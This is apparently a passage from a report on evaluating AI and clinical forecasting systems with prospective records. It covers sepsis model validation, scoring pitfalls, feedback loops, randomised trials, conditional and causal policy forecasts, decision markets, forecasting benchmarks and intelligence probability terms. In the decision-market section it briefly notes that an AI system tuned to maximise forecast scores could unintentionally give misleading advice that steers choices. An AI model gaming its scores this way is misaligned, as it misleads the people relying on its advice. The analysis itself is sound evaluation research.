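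CANAIRI, an international consortium, is drafting guidance. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project and argued that silent trials should do more than measure accuracy. A hospital can also use one to choose the score that triggers an alert, and to check whether the system works equally well for different groups of local patients and fits the way staff work. McCradden, who leads the project, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that silent trials should eventually become mandatory. A mandate would achieve little without rules for confirming outcomes, because a hospital could comply by running a silent trial for a month and publishing a single favorable result.

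### The Epic Sepsis Model

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis scored 30 and 12, and three without it scored 20, 8 and 5. The system orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC measures only discrimination, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

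Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the best-known outside test, reported an AUROC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the 2,552 sepsis patients, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

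Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures came from settlement rules. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the outside test, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this definition was imprecise and of little use to a hospital, though he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

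A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the patient's record. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the illness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the size of this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

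| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores from before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% |

With the doctors' suspicions removed, version 1 did slightly worse than chance. Part of the fall may be because less information was available early in a stay. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered relevant tests or treatment before the formal criteria were met, so early warnings were the ones that could have given them new information. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found much the same in two county emergency departments in Texas, where version 1 caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of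 zero minutes.

This leak resembles the one in language-model replays, but running the test live does not prevent it. A doctor's order reaches the model in real time, hours before the formal diagnosis, so even a silent trial with perfect timestamps can have the same flaw. The ledger should also record when staff first acted on a suspicion, and the evaluator should score forecasts made before that time separately.

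Version 2, released in 2022, is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each switched to the new version. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which measures a chemical in the blood that can rise in sepsis. When the model correctly flagged a patient, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84.

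The results still give a hospital reasons for caution. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also ignored scores from a patient's first hour if a basic blood count was not yet available, and they left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases at each site. They would appear in a ledger as missing forecasts, and the validation did not measure how well the model would have done on them.

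### One model with many scores

About three months after that study came out, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of version 2 on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The same forecasts had an AUROC of 0.86 when evaluated with one score per patient and 0.62 when evaluated hour by hour.

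The per-patient scoring used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it. For example, one patient might score 40 on the first day, 10 on the second and 30 on the third, just before sepsis begins, while another scores 20 and goes home healthy. Scored per patient, the system gets a perfect result because 30 is higher than 20. Scored per forecast, the 40 is a false alarm because no sepsis followed within eight hours. The 30 that preceded sepsis is higher than the 10 and the 20 but lower than the 40, so the system orders only two of three pairs correctly.

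Differences in length of stay add to the distortion. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm, while the median stay for those with sepsis was nearly seven days. Nurses on the wards would receive the alarms one by one and would see about 24 false alarms for every true one, compared with six in the scoring per patient.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alarms for several hours after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis tended to set off false alarms early, and the muting then silenced the alarms that would have come in time.

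Other researchers found a smaller drop. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for single forecasts with a four-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Both groups had trained the model on local patients, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score didn't benefit from most sepsis beginning early. These differences probably explain part of the gap.

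The scoring unit is one of several choices that can change version 2's AUROC without changing a single forecast.

| Choice | Higher AUROC | Lower AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring unit (Tuttle and colleagues) | 0.86 per patient | 0.62 per forecast |
| Definition of sepsis (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.94 with Medicare's quality measure | 0.85 with the federal surveillance definition |
| Patients included (same study) | 0.89 for everyone | 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department |
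| Forecasts included (same study) | 0.89 for all before sepsis began | 0.75 for those before the first lactate test |

The choice of patients matters because the emergency department sent 68% of these people home, and only 0.3% of those sent home had sepsis. Telling them apart from seriously ill patients is easy and raises the score, but it doesn't help the ward.

The Great Ormond Street model's accuracy fell by ten percentage points when it moved from old records to live patients. Changing the scoring unit lowered the AUROC of Epic's model by 24 points. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the date of a test is clearly not the only thing that can make its result misleading. Tuttle and colleagues call their study retrospective, yet the model had stored every forecast in silent mode before anyone knew the outcome. A vendor with equally reliable timestamps could have published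 only the 0.86. The hospital should therefore write the scoring unit, the time window, the definition of sepsis and any muting into the ledger's rules before the first forecast. If nurses will receive separate alarms, the main score should count separate alarms.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Once staff can see the forecasts, a good warning may prevent the event it predicted and then count as a false alarm in the record. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call a model in this position a "victim of its own success". In their example, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure may fall dangerously low within six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk.

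Suppose a system gives 100 patients a 40% chance of sepsis and another 900 patients a 2% chance, and that both figures are exactly right if nobody acts on them. In the second column below, staff see the forecasts and treat the 100 high-risk patients early, which prevents three-quarters of their cases. (The figures are invented.)

| | Forecasts hidden | Forecasts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 10 |
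| Sepsis among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Brier score | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| Skill against a baseline of 5.8% for everyone | 24% | −27% |

The system has prevented 30 cases of sepsis, but it now looks worse than a baseline that gives every patient the same risk. Its Brier score improves slightly, but only because sepsis is now rarer and rare events are easier to score well on. A hospital that judged the system by its skill score would switch it off. Retraining it on the new data could be worse. The new version would give these patients a 10% risk, and if staff treat only patients above 20%, these patients would go untreated and sepsis cases among them would return to about 40.

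A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a certain kind of transplant patient, so the hospital withholds the machine and these patients die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, its estimate for such patients falls to zero, even if the machine has by then improved enough to save some of them.

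In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a harmful model's AUROC can stay the same or even rise after launch. In their example, a cancer centre that used to give everyone palliative radiotherapy decides to reserve it for patients likely to survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each type of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

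Good calibration does not ensure that a model improves outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Its forecasts matched the old rates and still match the new ones, so the rates must be the same. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions, which goes slightly too far. A model that lets doctors skip a useless treatment would leave survival unchanged but spare patients the side effects.

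Sepsis alerts can distort their own records in both directions. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires organ failure, along with a culture and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection. An alert that prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics could therefore help create the outcome it predicted, while one that leads to early treatment could prevent the organ failure. The alerts in that study were live, so both effects were possible. The researchers report that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates, but the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts, so the comparison doesn't show what the rate would have been without alerts.

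The simplest way to keep forecasts from influencing care is to hide them from doctors in a silent trial. The trial measures patients' risk under usual care, which includes anything doctors do on their own suspicions. Once the hospital switches the alerts on, the forecasts can influence care.

After that, the hospital can hide the forecasts from the doctors of a random group of patients, known as a hold-out set. These patients can still receive all the same treatments. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that hospitals will generally need such groups to monitor and update their models, though the practice is not yet standard. Because the forecasts don't influence these patients' care, the hospital can use their outcomes to score and retrain the model. Comparing their outcomes with those of other patients also shows whether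 the forecasts help.

In the invented example, withholding warnings would lead to 30 preventable cases of sepsis for every 1,000 patients in the group. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes choosing the group's size by weighing that harm against the harm from a less accurate model, because a group that is too small gives too little data for retraining. Withholding warnings is easier to defend if nobody yet knows whether they help.

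A third remedy is to ask for a different forecast, such as the patient's risk if doctors give fluids now and the risk if they don't. Successful treatment then no longer counts as an error. But doctors can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, and they tend to treat the sickest patients, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients could make a good treatment look harmful. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally need data from randomised trials. They also recommend measuring how often staff follow a model's advice. If staff nearly always act on the warnings and the model's accuracy then falls, it may be because the warnings are helping staff prevent the outcomes the model predicts.

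### Why randomised trials are a rival standard

An accurate warning helps a patient only if it gives staff new information, they act on it, and the action works. Prediction records don't test any of these conditions, but a randomised trial tests all three together by comparing how patients fare with and without the system.

Version 1 of the Epic model, which did badly in Michigan, has passed such a trial. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital to two groups in 2019. For one group, the model's warning appeared in the patient's record and went to a pharmacist. For the other, the system recorded the time of each warning but showed it to nobody, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Among the 598 patients analyzed, the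 median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with warnings and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the first group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the second.

Mediocre forecasts may therefore have helped patients. However, the trial took place in one hospital and tested the warning and the pharmacist together. Involving a pharmacist early might have produced much of the gain with almost any reasonable warning.

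Trials of other sepsis systems have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in Thailand of a model with an AUROC of 0.93. Alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but shortened the median wait only from 50 minutes to 46.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) found no benefit from warnings in four children's emergency departments in Colorado. The researchers switched on the warnings in stages over five ten-week periods and compared 979 patients treated with the system in use with 352 treated without it. Doctors gave antibiotics and fluids within an hour of suspecting sepsis to 39.0% of patients treated with the system and 38.9% of those treated without it. The warnings might have made staff suspect sepsis sooner,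 but this measure could not have detected that because it counted time only from when they suspected it. The researchers found no reduction in septic shock either, but the interval ranged from a 47% cut in the odds to more than a doubling.

*3 Qs for QI* (University of Colorado School of Medicine, 2025) notes that these hospitals had been working to improve sepsis care for ten years. The same warnings might help more in a hospital with weaker care. Staff liked the system and were still using it six months after the trial, so their approval was a poor guide to whether it changed outcomes.

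Trials also have serious limits. They are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. The Cleveland trial tested version 1 in 2019, so we can't assume its result holds for version 2. Trials that measure deaths also need very many patients. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 7% and 12% of sepsis patients died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group. The four systems recorded only 7,401 cases between them. Most trials therefore measure something quicker, such as the time to antibiotics, and readers have to infer the effect on survival.

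Published trials may also overstate how well AI works. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported success on their main measure. Many of these systems may have worked, but some failed trials of medical AI have probably gone unpublished. In Kaplan and Irvin's study of heart trials, successes were far rarer among trials registered in advance.

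If a sound trial and the prediction record disagree about a system meant to change treatment, the trial should still take precedence. A hospital has good reason to keep sepsis warnings that get patients home sooner, even if they are inaccurate, and gains nothing from accurate warnings that leave patients no better off. The record is more useful before and after the trial. A silent trial beforehand can show cheaply that a system is too inaccurate to deserve a full trial, and a small hold-out set can later show whether a new version still works. The record can be the main standard when a forecast will not affect treatment, such as a forecast of how many beds a hospital will need next week.

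### Advice from a language model

The Great Ormond Street study also tested advice from a language model on working doctors. The model, BioClinical-BERT, is an older kind that processes medical text but does not hold conversations. Rigny and colleagues trained it further on the hospital's own records. The model turns a patient's record into a list of numbers, then finds the past patients whose lists are most similar, so that a doctor treating a child with a rare heart condition can see how comparable children fared.

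In a retrospective test on 50 patients, the language model predicted the length of stay more accurately overall than a panel of six clinicians. The researchers then ran a pilot on 25 cases in the cardiac intensive care unit. At each child's admission, doctors saw three similar past patients and rated how useful they were from 0 to 10. They repeated the ratings two weeks later, when they knew more about how the child had progressed. The average rose from 4.23 to 4.41, a change much smaller than the ratings' standard deviation of more than two points.

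The model predicted length of stay better than the panel, but the doctors' lukewarm ratings are a useful check on that result, because a system can predict length of stay well and still offer little that a doctor wants to know. However, the pilot had no comparison group and did not measure whether the advice changed decisions. A larger version could show the similar cases for a random half of admissions and ask every doctor for the probability that the child will have a serious complication. The hospital could then compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without the similar cases and, with enough patients, how the children in each group fared.

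## Prospective records in public policy

A hospital can score thousands of forecasts about similar patients, but a ministry has one country and makes many of its decisions only once. An adviser may give a finance minister two unemployment forecasts, one if the government cuts sales tax and one if it doesn't. The government then does one or the other, so nobody sees what the other choice would have done.

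Forecasts like these are conditional, so each gives the probability of an outcome if some event or decision occurs. When the condition never occurs, the forecast is void, which shrinks a record quickly. If an AI system forecasts the results of 100 proposed measures a year and the ministry adopts 15, the other 85 forecasts are void, and settling 500 would take about 33 years. The ministry can also ask the system what will happen without each measure. This adds 85 settled forecasts a year, but they mostly test whether the system can predict what happens when policy stays the same.

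The 15 adopted measures aren't a fair sample either if the system's forecasts influence which measures the ministry adopts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a forecast can affect which conditions occur. Like a sepsis warning, a policy forecast can change the outcome it predicts, but it can also stop a measure from being tried, which leaves no outcome to score. If a system wrongly predicts that a good measure will fail, the ministry may drop the measure, and the error will never appear in the record.

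### How a correct forecast can mislead

Even a settled conditional forecast may not answer the minister's question. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a downturn is coming. The government cuts sales tax in 80% of downturns, because it wants to soften them, and in only 10% of other years. The table gives the chance that unemployment passes 6%. (The figures are invented.)

| | If a downturn is coming | If not | Correct conditional forecast | Chance if the government simply chose this |
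|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | 60% | 5% | 48% | 21.5% |
| No tax cut | 70% | 10% | 15% | 28% |

The tax cut lowers the risk that unemployment will pass 6%, whether or not a downturn is coming. But out of 100 such situations, the government cuts the tax in 31, and a downturn is coming in 24 of those. Unemployment therefore passes 6% in about 48% of the cases with a tax cut and 15% of those without. An adviser who reports these figures is perfectly calibrated, but a minister who reads them as the effect of the tax cut will wrongly conclude that it triples the risk.

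The last column contains causal forecasts, which give the chance of the outcome if the government were to adopt the policy whatever the state of the economy. The minister needs these forecasts, but they would score worse in a ledger. Over many such cases, the adviser who reports the causal figures gets an average Brier score of 0.199, while the one who reports the conditional figures gets a better score of 0.166. A ministry that chose its adviser by score would pick the one who reports the conditional figures, and would be misled about the effect of adopting the policy.

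In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause a disaster costing more than $1 billion. The model's estimate was 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI, and 8% if it didn't. It put the law's chance of passing at 1.5%, reasoning that only a severe shock could get it passed so quickly and that the same shock would probably involve damage on that scale. The higher estimate did not reflect a prediction that a pause would cause disasters.

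*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested whether models pretrained to forecast time series could also estimate the effect of a price change. More data always improved their sales forecasts, but it improved their estimates of the price change's effect only when the prices in the data had not responded to demand. According to the paper, forecast accuracy alone can favour the models that are worst at predicting the effects of interventions. This is a serious problem for making ledgers the main standard, because a good record of ordinary forecasts may be little evidence of how well a model gives the advice a ministry most wants.

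### Asking for the effect directly

The easiest remedy is to ask for a causal forecast. FutureSearch instructs its system to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical in which other people react realistically. It says this works when one person decides, that person supplies the context, and the decision is imminent and hard to reverse. The decision then reveals little that the forecaster didn't already know. A foundation awarding a grant may meet all these conditions, but a parliament passing a law rarely will, and FutureSearch admits that it has not fixed its example of the AI law. The company cites its system's track record, but that record comes from ordinary forecasts, and its evidence for the causal ones is that the reasoning looks sound.

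Alexander describes another method, splitting the question by every factor that might affect both the policy and the outcome. In the sales-tax example, separate questions give 60% against 70% for downturns and 5% against 10% for other years, which reveals the benefit of the tax cut. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. However, most of those forecasts could never be checked against an outcome, and the bias returns if the list leaves out an important factor. Alexander says that at least one company does something like this but knows of no study of how well it works.

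*Forecasting the way I think about it* argues that nobody could score a forecast that holds everything except the policy constant, because a world in which only the policy changes can't occur.

### Letting chance make some decisions

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts bet on the result of each option and the decision-maker picks the one with the best forecast. Bets on the other options are void. Othman and Sandholm later showed that this can reward dishonesty. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert to bet believes that solar's chance is only one-third and agrees with the forecast for wind. The market pays experts for improving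 the forecast of whichever option the company chooses.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind was already right. If the expert corrects the solar figure but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse option, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction. An AI vendor could do the same unintentionally if it tuned its system for high scores and only adopted measures counted toward them.

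Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can guarantee forecasters do best by being honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker must also divide each score by the probability of the option it took. If a ministry follows the forecasts 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time, a forecast scored when it takes the other option counts for 20 times its raw score. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

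Randomising also removes the bias in the sales-tax example, because a lottery isn't more likely to pick a tax cut when a downturn is coming. But the ministry must sometimes choose the policy it believes is worse. It can give that policy a chance of only 1%, though a forecast about it then counts 100 times if the lottery picks it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that such small probabilities make the rewards vary wildly and expose whoever pays them to large losses.

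A simpler version is to set aside a random 5% of suitable decisions, settle those by coin toss and score only the forecasts about them. A ministry that makes 200 suitable decisions a year would score ten forecasts a year and need 50 years to reach 500. Few decisions are suitable. An official can toss a coin to choose which reminder letter to send to late taxpayers, but not to decide whether to close a border.

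Chen and colleagues also describe a method without randomising, in which a single expert recommends an option and gets a reward that depends on the outcome. The reward can give the expert an incentive to recommend what the decision-maker would prefer, but the method produces no probabilities to score in a ledger.

### Predicting planned experiments

Governments and researchers already test some policies in randomised trials, and an AI can forecast the results before anyone knows them. The control group shows what happens without the policy, so the trial measures the policy's effect.

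The most recent evidence comes from Vivalt, who gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15.

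Many policies have small effects, so small errors are easy to achieve. The fairer comparison is with simple baselines:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, papers since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's skill against the average effect in the other papers was therefore about 39%. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained 65% of them.

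By the strict definition this test was retrospective, because the results were public when the models answered, so the check for leakage matters. The models had no web access, and Vivalt used only papers released after each model's stated cutoff. A further search removed papers whose findings had come out earlier, for instance in a talk or on an author's website. Each model also had to flag any result it recalled. The models flagged some of the papers that the search had removed and none of those that remained. This check is weak on its own, since Li and colleagues found that models' explanations rarely reveal memory. Vivalt's better argument is that each model still beat the average-effect baseline after the removal of up to half the papers, starting with those it had forecast most accurately, which is where leaks should be if they explained its success.

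The sample is narrower than it looks, because most of Vivalt's initial 14,103 questions dropped out when no published result matched them closely enough. Detailed plans were also easier to forecast, so the results may not apply to a minister's half-formed proposal.

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated groups to predict each experiment's effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which matters to a treasury deciding whether a programme is worth its cost.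 Correlations were also lower in a second set of 15 very large studies. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found its system weak on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

People overestimate effects too. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 human forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was still informative, but expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy and more confident forecasters did worse. The forecasts came from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects predictions about planned studies, including recent ones on sales-tax exemptions for food in Papua New Guinea and subsidised rice seed for Indian farmers. If AI systems submitted forecasts there before the results arrived, the platform would provide a prospective record of their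 causal forecasts, with human forecasts as a baseline.

This is the most promising remedy, though it covers only policies that someone is willing to test. A trial in a few districts may also miss effects that appear only when the whole country adopts the policy, such as higher prices.

### Rerunning a simulated world

Real-world records can't show what would have happened under a policy that was not adopted. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get around this problem by using a simulated world that can be saved and rerun. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy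 the saved game, change one thing, let the copy run on and check the forecasts against the outcome.

The two changes were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. All nine models forecast the altered game more accurately when given information about the change, but the average gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062.

A further test on Claude Opus 4.5 is less encouraging. The model's Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the prompt included a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, the score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the model was reacting to the change itself and not just to the word "if". The two results are compatible if forecasts that ignored the change would have been even worse. In that case, the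 model adjusted in the right direction, but its forecasts were still no use to an adviser.

Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. The game has fixed rules and its computer opponents follow scripts, whereas real taxpayers and rival governments adapt. Better models have since replaced the ones tested. A single run of each altered game is also a noisy guide, so the researchers suggest replaying each game many times from the same start and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs.

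The evidence from real-world questions is thinner. Alexander, who talked to the institute's staff, reports their finding that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, but gives no figures. It looked to the staff as if the models hadn't fully understood what a condition was. They expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but wouldn't guess whether it is better or worse than an average smart person. They expect results from a new benchmark within months. Until then, a ministry shouldn't assume that a system near the top of ForecastBench is equally good at predicting a policy's effects.

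### What a budget office's record has changed

Some official forecasters published their errors long before language models existed. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget, does so every year. CBO reports that its June 2024 projections for fiscal 2025 were 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending, and that they overestimated the deficit by 0.7% of GDP. Its 2025 review of its economic forecasts goes back as far as 1976 and compares them with those of the administration and private forecasters.

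This record is public and regular, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the policy advice. Before calculating its errors, CBO updates the old projections to include laws passed since, using its estimates from about the time each law passed. Suppose it estimated that a tax cut would cost $100 billion in a year, and the true cost was $150 billion. The update removes $100 billion from projected revenue, and the other $50 billion is counted in the total error, together with errors about wages, profits and share prices. The effect of a single policy, such as tariffs, is hard to isolate. *The Accuracy of CBO’s Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives results with and without customs duties, but notes that this comparison doesn't capture the tariffs' indirect effects on income taxes.

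CBO says that its transparency work, which includes these evaluations, is meant partly to enhance its credibility. The record has at least given critics specific figures to argue about. The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) cites CBO's own average revenue error of 6% from 1983 to 2024 and accuses the office of repeatedly underestimating revenue. But a report by the group Open the Books, quoted in The Washington Stand, says that the same record contains overestimates about as often as underestimates. The opinion piece's criticism is better supported for corporate taxes, where the average error was 18% and CBO's forecasts were too low in five of the last six years.

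The record has not settled whether Congress should trust the office. Open the Books accepts that routine forecasts have been generally accurate but says the serious mistakes concern major laws, which the annual figures don't isolate. A 42-year average also doesn't show whether publishing the errors has improved the forecasts.

An AI adviser could join the comparison by submitting its own budget and economic forecasts on the same day as CBO. It would have to start with future years, because language models have memorised much of the economic data for past ones. A ministry that wants to judge policy estimates should keep the original estimate for each law as a separate entry and say in advance how it will work out what the law did.

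### Effects that take years

Many policies take a decade to show their main effects, and by then the ministry will have replaced the model that advised it. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems how likely a new research project was to halve respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. The two systems' estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The outcome won't be known for 14 years. The agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasts could be based on the same evidence and contain the same mistake.

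Simulated games give some idea of how accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. The nine models in Lee and colleagues' test averaged a Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.287 at 150 turns, which is worse than always answering 50%. Stronger models may not solve the problem. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster and may suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. In one set of Freeciv forecasts, the model gave a civilisation's treasury only a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, but at the longest horizons the treasury ended below that level about half the time.

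Intermediate indicators help if the evaluator picks those that best predict the final result. Suppose an adviser gives a pension reform a 10% chance of causing a funding crisis by 2040, and there is a 25% chance that fewer than half of workers will have joined the new scheme by 2028. If enrolment is that low, the adviser would raise the crisis forecast to 25%, and otherwise lower it to 5%. Learning the 2028 figure would improve the adviser's expected Brier score for 2040 from 0.09 to 0.0825. An indicator that would leave the forecast at 10% either way would not improve the expected score, however easy it is to settle.

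The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea to find questions about earlier events that would help forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It interviewed experts about which events would change their minds, then had eight superforecasters give conditional forecasts to measure how informative each question was. The resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

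But the forecasters' beliefs determine what counts as informative. If they are wrong about how enrolment affects pension funding, a system could predict enrolment perfectly and still be badly wrong about the crisis. The ledger should therefore keep the 2040 forecast open, along with the conditional forecasts that link it to 2028, so that a later evaluator can find out which failed.

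## Prospective records in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have paid for some of the largest experiments in scoring human forecasts. But their own reports often express probability in words such as "likely", which nobody can score until someone assigns them numbers.

### From words to numbers

Sherman Kent, often called the father of modern intelligence analysis, tried to get CIA analysts to use a few set expressions for the odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) describes an officer briefing colleagues on photographs of a new airfield. The officer could state the length of the runway as a fact, but it was a judgment that the airfield was "almost certainly" military. According to the note that now introduces the essay, Kent's efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". Wark's survey from the period, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found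 general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

Such disagreements can do harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, US military planners put its chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

Congress intervened after the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, a 2004 law required intelligence agencies to evaluate how well their reports expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 directive, ICD 203, put this into practice. A later version of the directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US agencies, assigns probability ranges to terms for likelihood. The last column of the table below shows the Brier scores that each range allows if the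 event happens.

| Terms | Probability | Brier score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 0.30 to 0.64 |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 0.003 to 0.04 |
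| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | 0.0001 to 0.003 |

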